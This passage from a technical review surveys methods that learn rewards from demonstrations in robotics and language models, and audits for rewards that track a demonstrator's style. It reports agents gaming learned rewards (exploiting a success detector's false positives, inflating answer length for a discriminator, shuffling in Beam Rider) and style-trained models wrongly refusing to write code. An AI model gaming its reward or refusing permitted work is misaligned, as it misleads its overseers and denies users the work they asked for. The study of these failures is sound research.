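
curve(η) = c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀

loss = the average of (R(run) − curve(η))²

where c, k, x₀ and y₀ set the curve's height, steepness and position. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, this gives the reward model a definite target, so it gains nothing by pushing the levels further and further apart.

The table shows the true scores of agents trained by both methods and the correlation between the learned and true rewards, averaged over five attempts.

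| Robot | Average demonstration | D-REX agent | SSRR agent | D-REX correlation | SSRR correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Hopper | 1,130 | 1,574 | 3,298 | −0.02 | 0.94 |
| Ant | 1,157 | 2,185 | 3,944 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

For each method, Chen and colleagues trained the agent on whichever of the five rewards correlated best with the true one. Someone who needed to learn a reward wouldn't have the true one to compare against, so the agents' scores are somewhat optimistic.

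The high correlations also don't rule out a reward for smoothness, since smoothness and true performance both fall as noise increases. SSRR's targets still depend only on the noise level. The agents' scores are better evidence that the reward captures the task, because a robot rewarded only for moving smoothly would be unlikely to score about three times as high as its demonstrators.

The team also taught a real robot arm a topspin stroke in table tennis from five human demonstrations. Because the team couldn't safely feed uniformly random speeds to the arm's joints, it added smooth, random disturbances and used more of them at higher noise levels. In its successful strokes, the trained robot returned the ball 32% faster than the demonstrations did. Smooth disturbances should make jerkiness a much weaker clue, but the team chose them because of how it controlled the arm and didn't test how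 they affected the learned reward.

Using noise to produce worse demonstrations has other limitations. In a follow-up paper, *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) point out that the damage depends on whether the noise occurs at a critical moment. They also note that noisy runs don't represent every way of doing a task badly. For example, adding noise to skilled tree-chopping will rarely produce a run that goes smoothly past every tree. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) adds that performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex tasks. Tien and colleagues also used recordings made with noise in their tests, and even with correct labels, these mostly led to poor agents.

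### Putting the expert back on top

Some methods combine a graded ranking with the rule that demonstrations rank above agent behaviour, which again lets the reward capture the demonstrator's manner instead of the task. Liu and colleagues ranked real demonstrations above simulated noisy runs, so a reward model could identify the real demonstrations by any small inaccuracy in the simulation.

Sikchi and colleagues added levels to the expert-over-agent rule in two ways. With k as the fixed target for the better behaviour, their loss is

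loss = the average of R² over worse behaviour + the average of (R − k)² over better behaviour

The automatic version creates intermediate levels by blending the agent's recorded situations with the expert's. If a joint is at 10 degrees in the agent's recording and 30 degrees in the expert's, a halfway blend puts it at 20 degrees and gets a target of k/2. This makes the reward smoother and easier to learn from, but it adds no information about the task. A habit that separates the expert from the agent still earns reward, but the reward rises gradually instead of abruptly.

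With one expert recording for each of five simulated robots, the two variants of this version scored 87% to 101% of the expert's performance. On a humanoid robot they reached 97% and 94%, while the best earlier method reached 78%. The agents learned efficiently but didn't clearly beat their demonstrator.

The other version adds rankings by true reward. For two tasks with a robotic hand, opening a door and turning a pen, the team ranked 10 recordings from another agent's training and combined these rankings with the expert-over-agent pairs. This was the only method that solved both tasks. The automatic version failed, and T-REX didn't reach the expert's level, so the agent seems to have needed both the rankings and the pairs.

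The two kinds of label can still conflict. Suppose k is 10 and the agent succeeds in its own manner. The expert-over-agent rule sets a target of 0 for that behaviour, while a ranking that puts similar behaviour at the top sets a target of 10. If both count equally, the reward settles at 5. The expert gets 10 for the same success, so half of the expert's reward is for manner. Sikchi and colleagues report that their agents performed well but that the learned rewards weren't robust or reusable.

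### Later counts as better

Demonstrations can also be ranked by time, without anyone judging them. Brown and colleagues repeated their robot experiments with the demonstrations ordered by when the training program had produced them, assuming that a learner improves. The results were mostly comparable to those with rankings by true score. Ranking by time is reasonable as long as the learner keeps improving, but anything else that changes during training, such as movement becoming less random, could also predict the order.

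Ranking moments within one attempt is riskier, as with NotYourRL's rule that later clips beat earlier ones. T-REX used a milder version of this rule. In every Atari game except Enduro, the clip from the better demonstration started no earlier than the clip from the worse one. The team found that this worked better than choosing clips at random, and suggested that it encourages a reward that rises as the game progresses. But a model could also predict the labels from which clip started later. This does little harm in Breakout, because fewer bricks remain as the score rises, but it may have contributed to the high reward for long games in Pong.

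Many robot reward models use time even more directly, labelling each frame of a successful demonstration by its position in the recording, so the halfway frame gets 0.5. *TimeRewarder* (2025) learns from the time between pairs of frames in expert videos. Agents trained on its reward and a success signal did better on nine tasks than agents trained on the simulator's own detailed reward. Time is therefore often a useful guide, especially when a task is short and people do it at a steady pace.

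Such labels also depend on the demonstrator's pace. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) points out that a slow but correct attempt has more time left than a fast one in the same situation. Pauses and when someone stops recording affect the labels too. An agent could then earn a reward for reaching scenes that usually come late, such as an arm moving away from the table, even if it skipped the work in between.

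### Replacing time with annotated stages

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SARM*, studied this problem with robots that fold T-shirts. Some shirts take much longer to flatten than others, so a fully flattened shirt could be labelled anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 of the way through the task. Their stage-aware reward model uses labels based on what has happened to the shirt:

1. People watch the demonstrations and mark where each stage begins and ends, such as grabbing, flattening and folding.
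2. A program calculates the average share of a demonstration that each stage takes.
3. Every demonstration gets the same progress value at the end of a given stage. Within a stage, progress rises steadily with time.
4. One network learns to recognise the stage from camera images and joint positions, and another estimates progress within it.

For a frame in stage k, the label is

progress = the average shares of all earlier stages + the average share of stage k × the fraction of stage k completed so far

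Suppose one person flattens a shirt in 10 seconds and folds it in 40, while another takes 120 seconds to flatten it and 30 to fold it. Labels based on time alone give the flattened shirt 0.2 in the first recording and 0.8 in the second. Flattening takes up an average of half the time in a recording, so stage labels give the flattened shirt 0.5 in both. Pace still affects the labels within a stage. If the second person pauses for 12 of the 120 seconds spent flattening, the label rises by 0.05 during the pause even though the shirt hasn't changed.

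Chen and colleagues tested the model on 36 attempts by a real robot, split equally between successes, partial successes and failures. It classified 35 correctly. ReWiND, an earlier model that labels frames by time, classified 27 correctly. The team also trained their model on demonstrations with rewound sections, to teach it that progress can go backwards. Without these, it classified only 30 attempts correctly and missed a quarter of the failures, even though its error on held-out human demonstrations was slightly lower.

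The team then used the reward to choose which parts of 200 hours of demonstrations a robot should copy, giving more weight to parts with more predicted progress. The table shows how many of 12 trials succeeded after the longest training.

| How the robot learned | Folding a flattened shirt | Folding a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Copying all demonstrations equally | 1 | 0 |
| Copying only demonstrations under 2 minutes | 7 | 0 |
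| Copying weighted by ReWiND | 6 | 3 |
| Copying weighted by SARM | 10 | 8 |

The stage labels largely avoid the confusion between demonstrator and agent. They compare moments within human demonstrations, so a habit that people show throughout the task can't predict progress. The model also judged nearly all of the robot's attempts correctly, even though they included misgrasps and back-and-forth movements that are unusual in human recordings. But the team discarded demonstrations that didn't contain the prescribed sequence of stages, so the model may undervalue a robot that folds a shirt in another valid order. These robots also copied selected human behaviour. The main T-shirt experiments didn't test an agent trained to maximise the reward directly, which would be more likely to exploit the reward's errors.

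People must annotate the stages of each new task. *SARM2* (2026) tries to reduce this work by recognising general types of action that occur in many tasks. *Grana* (2026) gives an example of a label that tracks progress rather than activity. After a robot drops a screw, it spends about 19 seconds picking up a drill, moving it around and putting it back. The progress label stays at 6/9 throughout and reaches 7/9 only after the robot has inserted the screw. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) instead estimates the chance of eventual success, which can stay level during unimportant movements and fall after a mistake.

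### Using unfinished demonstrations to tune a success detector

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) uses demonstrations to improve the instructions for a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images or video. The model classifies a robot's attempt as a success or failure. With a generic instruction, it often labelled attempts successful too early, and in one task the agent learned to collect reward from these errors without ever succeeding.

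Their method, Demo2Reward, cuts each demonstration off after every possible number of frames. A person labels when the task is complete, so the same recording provides both unfinished and successful examples. Another vision-language model looks at the mistakes and proposes a better instruction, which the program keeps if it raises

the share of unfinished clips correctly rejected + 0.01 × the share of successful clips correctly accepted

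On a task that involved moving a can, three demonstrations were enough to cut the rate of false successes from 26.1% to 0%, but the share of real successes that the model recognised also fell, from 100% to 68.8%. The formula still scored the new instruction much higher than the original, at 1.007 against 0.749, but an instruction that rejected everything would have scored 1.000. To avoid that outcome, the team repeats the search from different starting points and keeps the best result. The percentages come from the demonstrations that the program used to choose the instruction, so they may overstate the model's accuracy on new attempts.

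The agents' performance provides an independent test. On four simulated tasks, rewards from the improved instructions raised success by up to 40% compared with the best existing vision-language rewards. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the agent did about as well as one trained with a hand-written success check. After about 100 attempts, its success rate was 20% higher than with the generic instruction.

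Demo2Reward prevents the demonstrator's identity from predicting the label, for the same reason as the finished-episode detector of Żołna and colleagues. The instructions are readable, and some describe the task directly, such as the mug being fully under the coffee machine. Others depend on how objects happen to look. One described a blue stick as red, apparently because of its appearance next to the gripper.

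How late a clip ends could still be a clue to success, because the successful clips are always the longest ones from a demonstration. If people always let go of the can and move the arm away, the chosen instruction could require that movement as well as the can's correct position. Gumbsch and colleagues didn't test whether the successes the model missed looked less like the demonstrations.

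## Does the same thing happen in language models?

Researchers apply the same rule to text by labelling a reference answer, written by a person or a stronger model, as better than whatever the model being trained wrote in reply to the same question. The ideal score for an answer is again the log-ratio of its frequency among the references to its frequency among the model's answers. Many features can reveal where an answer came from, such as its length, headings, apologies and stock phrases. Unlike a robot, which can't change the colour of its gripper, a language model can reproduce nearly all of these features, so training can easily bring its manner closer to the references. Researchers need to measure separately whether its answers also become more correct.

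### Training without a separate reward model

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced a method called SPIN. It starts from a model that has already learned to imitate a set of reference answers, and repeats three steps:

1. The current model answers questions from the training set.
2. A program labels each reference answer as better than the model's own answer.
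3. Training on these labels produces a new model, which becomes the current model.

SPIN borrows a shortcut from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training language models on preferences. Instead of using a separate reward model, it scores an answer by how much more likely the new model is to give it than the old model was:

score(answer) = λ × log(p_new(answer) / p_old(answer))

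loss = −log σ(score(reference) − score(own answer))

Here λ is a constant that the researchers choose. If λ is 0.1, doubling the probability of the reference and halving the probability of the model's own answer lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.63.

Chen and colleagues prove that in the ideal case the new model's probabilities are proportional to

p_old(answer) × (p_ref(answer) / p_old(answer))^(1/λ)

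where p_ref is the answer's frequency among the references. If λ is 1, the new model matches the references after one round. If λ is smaller, it overshoots. Suppose 60% of the references open with a disclaimer, but only 40% of the model's answers do. The ideal update raises the model's share to 44% with λ at 5, to 60% with λ at 1, and to more than 99.9% with λ at 0.1. Chen and colleagues used 0.1 for the first three rounds and 5 for the last. Real training stops well short of the ideal, and a later round would correct an excess of disclaimers, but even a small difference in manner can create strong pressure.

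The model has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and was trained on 50,000 questions. The table gives scores in percent on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems; TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model chooses true statements over common misconceptions; and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The last column gives the average over these three tests and three others.

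| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.8 | 43.7 | 60.9 | 58.1 |
| More imitation of the references | 25.9 | 44.4 | 57.9 | 57.2 |
| SPIN, one round | 35.1 | 49.2 | 60.0 | 60.8 |
| SPIN, four rounds | 39.0 | 54.9 | 60.0 | 63.2 |
| DPO with 62,000 preferences judged by GPT-4 | 33.4 | 55.2 | 58.5 | 61.3 |

These tests have known answers, so they measure correctness separately from resemblance to the references. A gain of 12 points in mathematics is hard to attribute to tone alone. However, the MMLU score fell slightly, so the model doesn't seem to have gained much factual knowledge. The references came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models, although Chen and colleagues describe them as human. The labels therefore mostly ranked a stronger model's answers above a weaker one's, and most of these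 rankings may well have been right.

Two of the paper's examples show that a model can learn the reference answer's manner with or without its substance. When asked how people in Southampton commute, the starting model gave precise percentages that it had probably made up. The reference answer said that it had no current data and described the main forms of transport. After one round, the model did the same, which is an improvement. Another question asked how the economy of Horsham, an English town, compared with nearby towns. The reference answer again said that it had no recent data, and suggested looking up official statistics. After three rounds, the model's answer included the same disclaimer but then quoted a growth forecast of 2.3% a year, so the model had learned the disclaimer without the caution it was supposed to express.

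### Giving a correct answer or matching the demonstrator

A mathematics problem can have millions of correct solutions that differ only in wording and layout. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, argue that a model usually needs to produce just one of them. They define its value as

V = the average of r(question, answer) over questions and the model's answers

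where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The goal is for V to be nearly as high as the demonstrator's, however different the wording.

Ordinary imitation instead raises the probability of the exact answers in the demonstrations. Joshi and colleagues show that this works if the demonstrator's way of choosing answers belongs to a small, known family, but that is a strong assumption to make about a person. Suppose every question has 10 correct answers, and the demonstrator picks with equal probability from some subset of them. Each question then has 1,023 possible subsets, so demonstrators who follow the same rule about what is correct could have any of 1,023 to the power of 100 ways of choosing answers to 100 questions.

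Joshi and colleagues therefore assume only that the rule for correctness belongs to a small family. They prove that imitation can fail under this assumption, and give another method that succeeds. If the demonstrator is always right, its error shrinks roughly in proportion to

log(number of candidate rules) / number of demonstrations

With a million candidate rules, the logarithm is only about 14, so a few thousand demonstrations could be enough, regardless of how many correct answers each question has.

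This result is about imitation, not about comparisons between references and a model's answers. But SPIN has the same goal as imitation, since Chen and colleagues prove that its training stops changing the model only when the model gives every answer as often as the references do. So training would still change a model that always gave one correct answer.

However, the theory doesn't remove the need to decide what counts as manner. The guarantee has to hold whichever candidate rule is true, so if under one candidate an answer is correct only when it sounds like the demonstrator, the method has to satisfy that rule too. Someone must leave such rules out of the family beforehand, and the demonstrations don't show which ones to leave out.

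### A critic for problems with checkable answers

RARO offers a cleaner test. Cai and colleagues use one language model as both the policy and the critic. The policy works through a problem and gives an answer. The critic compares this answer with an expert's, reasons in writing about which is the expert's, and then picks one or declares a tie.

Two of the tasks were Countdown, in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24, and DeepMath, a collection of varied mathematics problems. A program checked the final answers in both, so the accuracy figures don't depend on the critic's output or on how closely the model's answers resemble the expert's.

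The table shows accuracy in percent for models of different sizes, where B means billions of parameters. The method in the third row uses inferred preferences without a critic. It starts from the imitation model and applies DPO for up to three rounds, always preferring the expert's answer. That row's figures are for the best round.

| Training | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 1.5B | DeepMath, 3B | DeepMath, 7B |
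|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 29.6 | 39.4 | 44.2 |
| Imitation of expert answers | 40.7 | 35.7 | 39.0 | 42.3 |
| DPO, expert always preferred | 40.4 | 33.0 | 34.2 | 36.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 41.3 | 49.1 | 57.5 |
| Reward for correct answers | 57.7 | 50.9 | 55.8 | 66.2 |

RARO performed nearly as well as training on the true reward in Countdown, and it beat every other method that had no access to correctness. By contrast, the method that always prefers the expert's answer never improved on the imitation model it started from. It made the two larger models about five points worse on DeepMath, and its accuracy on Countdown fell to about 32% in the second and third rounds.

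False negatives could explain some of this damage. One of the paper's Countdown puzzles uses the numbers 19, 11, 48 and 6. If the expert answers 48/(19 − (11 + 6)) and the model answers 48/(19 − 11 − 6), both are right, but the simple rule labels the model's answer as worse. A critic that does the arithmetic can label them a tie. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because RARO's policy learned to work through problems before answering, while the imitation model learned to answer directly.

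The tasks also gave the critic little of the demonstrator's manner to reward, because it received only the final answers, without the working. In DeepMath, an answer might be a number or a short equation. Written explanations would contain many more clues to their source.

When Cai and colleagues stopped the critic from reasoning before its verdict, it declared a tie every time, and the trained model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.9%. When the critic had no expert answer for comparison, the reward became much noisier and the model's accuracy was 36.9%. The full critic probably made many mistakes too. It eventually declared ties about 70% of the time, although the model answered only 41% of the test problems correctly. If the model's accuracy was similar during training, the critic must have judged many wrong answers equal to the expert's, and each of these earned the model a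 reward of 0.6.

The researchers also used the critic to choose between the model's own answers, comparing 16 answers to each problem in a knockout tournament. The tournament included no expert answers, so recognising the expert couldn't help. Accuracy on DeepMath rose from 41.6% to 53.6% for the smallest model and from 57.8% to 68.4% for the largest. This is good evidence that the critic could judge correctness, but some of that ability may not have come from adversarial training. The untrained 3B model also gained about 10 points with the same tournament settings, apparently by judging its own answers.

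### A critic for poems

The third task was writing poems, where answers are longer and no program can check them. Cai and colleagues took about 40,000 human poems, had GPT-5 write a prompt for each, and trained the critic to tell the human poem from the model's. GPT-5 then judged new poems on literary quality and how well they followed the prompt. It chose the largest RARO model's poem over the human one 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% for imitation.

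GPT-5's judgements didn't directly reward resemblance to the original poem, but they weren't a check of correctness either. Training was also less stable than in mathematics. The policy's and critic's rewards fluctuated, as did the scores on held-out prompts, although those scores improved overall. Cai and colleagues suggest that some of the fluctuation may reflect real ambiguity, since several styles of poem can be equally good. They also note that the critic may prefer very different answers at different points in training, even when it explains its choices in writing.

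### Imitating a chatbot

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used a discriminator to train small student models on the answers of a teacher model, GPT-5-Chat. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), uses the same loss as DIP-RL and always labels the teacher's answer as better than the student's. The discriminator gives each whole answer a score, which is the student's reward. During a warm-up, the student learns to imitate the teacher's answers and the discriminator learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. The two networks then train together on 200,000 questions from a public chat service.

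The students' scores improved when GPT-4o rated their answers against its own. GAD raised the largest student's score from 50.0 to 52.1, slightly above the teacher's 51.7, while ordinary imitation raised it to 50.6. People also preferred GAD's answers in most comparisons. But none of the tests had checkable answers. GPT-4o's instructions listed accuracy alongside helpfulness, relevance and level of detail, so a more detailed answer could score higher without being more accurate.

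Chi and colleagues also measured how often the largest student used the same short sequences of words as the teacher. Imitation produced more overlap than GAD but a lower score from GPT-4o. Chi and colleagues conclude that GAD better captures the teacher's overall style. GAD's higher score therefore didn't come from copying phrases, but the result doesn't show whether it came from matching the teacher's style or the quality of its answers.

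Another experiment tested what happens when the discriminator stops learning. The researchers trained it on the answers of a fixed student, froze it, and then used it to train the student further. After about 300 steps, the student was writing replies of up to 1,300 tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas the teacher averaged 329 on the main test set. The discriminator had evidently learned to give higher scores to something that long answers contain. A slight preference for longer answers could be harmless among the answers it had trained on but reward extreme length later, much like the bonus for joint speed that made Tien and colleagues' robot arm spin.

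Continually updating the discriminator kept training stable for thousands of steps, and Chi and colleagues report no sign that the student exploited it. But all five students wrote longer answers to the chat questions after GAD, by 11% to 36%. They averaged 372 to 439 tokens, well above the teacher's average, while students trained by imitation stayed within about 3% of the teacher's average. The researchers rejected versions whose answers were unacceptably long before choosing the highest-scoring ones, so GAD may lengthen answers more than these figures show.

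Longer answers may have helped with GPT-4o, but they can't easily explain the whole improvement. On a different set of questions, the largest student's answers were only 5% longer, but its score still rose from 50.0 to 51.6.

### How small differences become large rewards

The way these methods turn scores into updates can increase the influence of manner. GAD's student writes eight answers to each question, and the training algorithm calculates an advantage for each:

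advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose four answers to one question score 0, 1, 2 and 3 because they differ greatly in quality. Four answers to another question are all correct but score 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03 because of small differences in tone. Both groups get the same advantages, so the difference in tone affects training as strongly as the difference in quality.

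Cai and colleagues removed the division by standard deviation from RARO because they found it introduced bias. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) also identifies converting the critic's scores into advantages as the main difficulty when a critic replaces live feedback from the teacher.

### Length when people provide the labels

Reward models can also favour surface features when human judges supply the labels. In *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024) trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. People had chosen the better of two summaries for each post, and the chosen summaries averaged 40 tokens. After imitating these, the model wrote summaries of about 44 tokens. The researchers then trained it on the human choices with DPO, and its summaries grew to 69 tokens after 200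 steps and 128 after 4,000.

The judges had preferred summaries of about 40 tokens, so they can hardly have wanted ones three times as long. More likely, the preferred summary was often a little longer or more complete than the other, and training extended this pattern too far. People compared the summaries to produce these labels, so human judgement alone doesn't prevent a model from relying on length. When the labels depend only on where each answer came from, though, the reward can favour length even if no one thinks longer answers are better.

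### Aiming for the demonstrations' reward

Rita and colleagues propose a different use for demonstrations. In reward calibration from demonstration (RCfD), the model tries to match the score that an existing reward model gives to the demonstration, instead of maximising its own score:

new reward = −(R(model's answer) − R(demonstration))²

If the demonstration scores 4, an answer that scores 4 gets the maximum reward of 0, while answers that score 2 or 6 get −4. Training therefore does not push the model toward the extreme scores that often come from errors in the reward model.

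The researchers demonstrated the danger with a reward for text to which a language model assigns high probability. A model trained to maximise this reward wrote repetitive, unnatural text that scored higher than the human passages. With calibration, its text matched the human score, and a separate language model rated the text as more natural than before training. Maximising a reward for positive film reviews also produced very unnatural text, which calibration prevented.

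For summaries, they used a reward model that had learned from human preferences. The table gives average scores and lengths.

| Summaries | Reward | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.14 | 40 |
| Model before training | 0.45 | 115 |
| Imitation | 0.03 | 44 |
| Maximising the reward | 5.64 | 95 |
| Calibrating the reward | 4.17 | 138 |
| Calibrating the reward and the length | 4.23 | 39 |

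After imitation training, the summaries were the right length but scored even lower than before. Calibration gave them the right score, but they were more than three times too long until the researchers also matched length. Because calibration constrains only the quantities it matches, a good answer in a different manner can earn the full reward. This is useful when the unmatched features are irrelevant habits, but someone has to notice which features matter and add them.

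RCfD also penalises answers that are better than the demonstration, and it depends on a reward model that already measures the task reasonably well. If the reward model mostly measures the demonstrator's manner, training will push the model towards an ordinary amount of that manner instead of an extreme one. Calibration might have stopped Chi and colleagues' frozen discriminator from rewarding 1,300-token replies, provided the discriminator scored those replies above the teacher's answers, but neither paper tests calibration with a frozen discriminator.

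### When the writer's style is the task

Someone who wants help writing emails may want the emails to sound like their own. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduces DITTO (Demonstration ITerated Task Optimization) for this purpose. DITTO uses DPO to train a model on comparisons that rank the person's own writing above the current model's, and the current model's above that of earlier versions. In each batch, 70% of the comparisons are between the person and the current model, 20% between the person and an earlier model, and 10% between two versions of the model.

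Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO on 20 writers, using seven emails, blog posts or news articles from each. GPT-4 read a text by the writer and chose which of two generated texts sounded more like it. DITTO won 77% of its comparisons with other methods on average, while imitation won about 65% and SPIN about 57%. The test measured only resemblance, so a news article full of mistakes could have won. Resemblance was the researchers' goal, but ignoring mistakes would be a serious flaw in a test of a mathematics tutor.

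Shaikh and colleagues also asked 16 people to write example emails and then choose between new ones without knowing which method had produced them. This came closer to measuring what people want, because participants could reject an email that sounded like them but was unsuitable. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons, imitation won 55.5%, and GPT-4 won 46.9% when participants wrote their own instructions for it. GPT-4 used more stock phrases than DITTO, such as hoping that a message finds the reader well. The researchers suspect that GPT-4's earlier training on human feedback caused this. If so, a style that many judges had accepted didn't suit the individual participants.

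Comparing the author with an improving model is less of a problem here than in a task with many correct answers. If the model's email still doesn't sound like the author, the label preferring the author's email is right, even when the model's email is otherwise excellent. On the emails and blog posts, DITTO won 70.1% of comparisons when it kept producing new texts during training, and 57.3% when it used only texts produced at the start. But its performance declined after more than six rounds, probably because it had begun to overfit the few examples.

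Learning a person's style also affected what the models could do. After training, some refused to write computer programs, with replies such as "I have no idea how to write code." Nothing in the emails and articles used for training gave a reason to prefer that answer. Shaikh and colleagues had stored what each model learned in a small add-on to the original network, so they could restore its programming ability by switching the add-on off for other requests.

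## Which checks reveal a reward for manner?

An agent can do its task well, and its reward model can predict almost every held-out preference, even if the reward mostly measures resemblance to the demonstrator. A useful check has to distinguish reward for doing the task from reward for resembling the demonstrator. The easiest checks only require scoring some recordings, while the most demanding one requires training a new agent.

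### Scoring human failures and agent successes

Early in training, most human clips show success and most agent clips show failure, so a reward for success and a reward for looking human both predict the labels. The two rewards disagree about human failures and agent successes. This suggests a four-cell audit:

1. Collect human successes, human failures, agent successes and agent failures. The reward model shouldn't have trained on any of the human clips, because it may have memorised them.
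2. Score every clip and average the scores within each group.
3. Calculate the gap due to success, which is the difference between successes and failures from the same source.
4. Calculate the gap due to source, which is the difference between human and agent clips with the same outcome.

In the worked example with the later agent, the learned reward adds 0.75 for success and 4.39 for the demonstrator's style. The style appears in 90% of human clips and 10% of agent clips, so it raises the average reward of human clips over agent clips by 0.8 × 4.39, or 3.51.

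| Source | Success | Failure | Gap due to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.70 | 3.95 | 0.75 |
| Agent | 1.19 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Gap due to source | 3.51 | 3.51 | |

The average human failure scores far above the average agent success, which is a clear sign that the reward model is rewarding manner. With 50 clips in each group, the sampling error on each gap would be about 0.26, so even the small gap due to success would be detectable. The audit needs repeating as the agent improves, because the same reward model would have passed against the early agent, when the gap due to success was 5.89.

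A gap in reward that comes from who produced the clip isn't always a fault, since people sometimes want the demonstrator's manner too. Someone would have to watch the clips and decide whether the difference matters.

The audit is only a proposal, and its main practical difficulty is finding recordings of human failures. According to *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, the large collections of human-controlled robot recordings consist mostly of successes. Researchers would usually have to collect failures specifically for the audit, and people who fail on purpose may not move like people who make real mistakes. Recordings of another task, such as Novoseller and colleagues' recordings of people looking for caves, can sometimes help, although the different scenery could affect their scores.

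*Robometer* (2026) tested failure detection on 30 successful and 70 failed attempts by one type of robot. Such a test measures how much the reward differs between success and failure. It would also have to compare people with agents to measure how much the reward depends on who made the attempt.

The missing comparison could matter for Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, who learn a reward from successful demonstrations alone. Their model predicts how a network's representation of the camera image should change over a short interval, then compares this with the actual change:

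reward = direction × size − 0.3 × (1 − size)

Here direction is 1 if the change is in exactly the predicted direction, and size is the smaller of the two changes divided by the larger. A robot that makes the right change at half the predicted rate gets a size of 0.5 and a reward of 0.35 instead of 1. This helps catch a robot that has stalled, but might also penalise one that is just slower than the demonstrators. The prediction uses recent images, so the model may adjust to a slower pace. Comparing slow agent successes with human ones would show whether it does.

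### A rough audit of a Beam Rider reward

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) reports enough scores from the Atari game Beam Rider for a rough version of the audit. The team learned a reward from ranked demonstrations played by a program. One of the researchers then recorded human play, including a game in which the player didn't shoot and flew towards enemy bullets. The team also scored an agent trained on the true game score, and another that survived by moving left and right between the enemies' lines of fire. The table converts their results to rates per 1,000 steps.

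| Player | Game points | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Human playing well | 1,092 | 12.4 |
| Human playing badly on purpose | 0 | 6.6 |
| Agent trained on the true score | 1,068 | 18.4 |
| Agent that shuffled | 1 | 14.4 |

Good play earned about 6 more reward than bad play when the human played, and about 4 more when the agents played. The agents earned more than the human in both cases, by about 6 for good play and 8 for bad play. An agent that scored almost nothing therefore earned more reward than a good human player. The demonstrations came from a program, so the reward may favour something about how programs play.

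The evidence is weak because there is only one recording of each kind of human play. The agents' recordings were also twice as long, so they may have reached parts of the game that earn more reward. The two sets of scores may also come from separate runs of the method, and the team had picked the shuffling agent because it exploited an earlier version of the reward. Still, the human recordings alone would have given no warning, because the reward ranked all four in the correct order, including one in which the player only pretended to play.

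### Splitting the failures by type

An average over all failures can hide the one that matters. In the drawer task, Robometer's overall accuracy of 85% hid an accuracy of only 54% against wrong-drawer failures. Luo and colleagues show that the overall figure is a weighted average:

overall accuracy = λ × accuracy against wrong-drawer failures + (1 − λ) × accuracy against other failures

where λ is the share of failures that opened the wrong drawer. That share was about 17%, so accuracy against the other failures must have been about 91%, which kept the overall figure high.

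Scoring each type separately can predict what training will do. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a decoy. Luo and colleagues scored the untrained robot's attempts in three arrangements of the cubes and predicted that Robometer would encourage stacking the decoy in only one of them. Training then raised the rate of stacking the decoy from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not raise it in the other two.

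When preferences are inferred, the recordings of human failures should include some that look skilful but achieve nothing, such as someone walking smoothly past every tree. The audit still can't show how the reward model would score behaviour that nobody has recorded.

### Changing the picture

If a reward model uses an irrelevant clue, changing that clue should change the score even though the outcome stays the same. A researcher could recolour the gripper in an agent's video, or save the video in the demonstrators' compression format, and score it again.

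Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, combined such edits with two ways of choosing what to edit. One calculates how much a small change in each pixel would affect the reward. The other blurs one region of the image at a time and records how much the reward changes. Both produce a map of the parts of the image that affect the reward most.

In a simple grid world, an agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square in one of two corners. The reward model learned from an expert's play labelled with the true reward. The agent covered the goal when it reached it, so the model learned to give a reward of 1 whenever no goal was visible. When the researchers deleted the goal from the picture, the model gave a reward close to 1 although the agent had not reached it. The model gave a reward close to 0 when they added a second goal, even though the agent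 had just reached the first.

New agents trained on such a model in a world with two goals did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, even though the model looks badly broken. The learned reward was about 0 at a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, so going to a goal was still the best option. Michaud and colleagues point out that this reward would fail badly if the world contained an object that made all the goals disappear.

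They found a similar clue in the Atari game Seaquest, where the reward model relied mainly on the displayed score. Any change in the display showed that the player had earned points, so the model did not need to recognise the digits. In Breakout the display updates one step too late to be useful, and the model followed the ball instead. Removing the display made the Seaquest reward much noisier, and an agent trained on that reward scored 540, against 712 with the display. But agents trained on the true reward also did worse without the display, scoring 934 against 1,746.

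Edits can show that a reward depends on a clue, but not how much harm the clue will do in training. Researchers also have to think of the right edit. Changing a colour is easy, but making a clumsy robot's movements look human without changing what they achieve is much harder. Michaud and colleagues warn that their methods aren't guaranteed to reveal problems.

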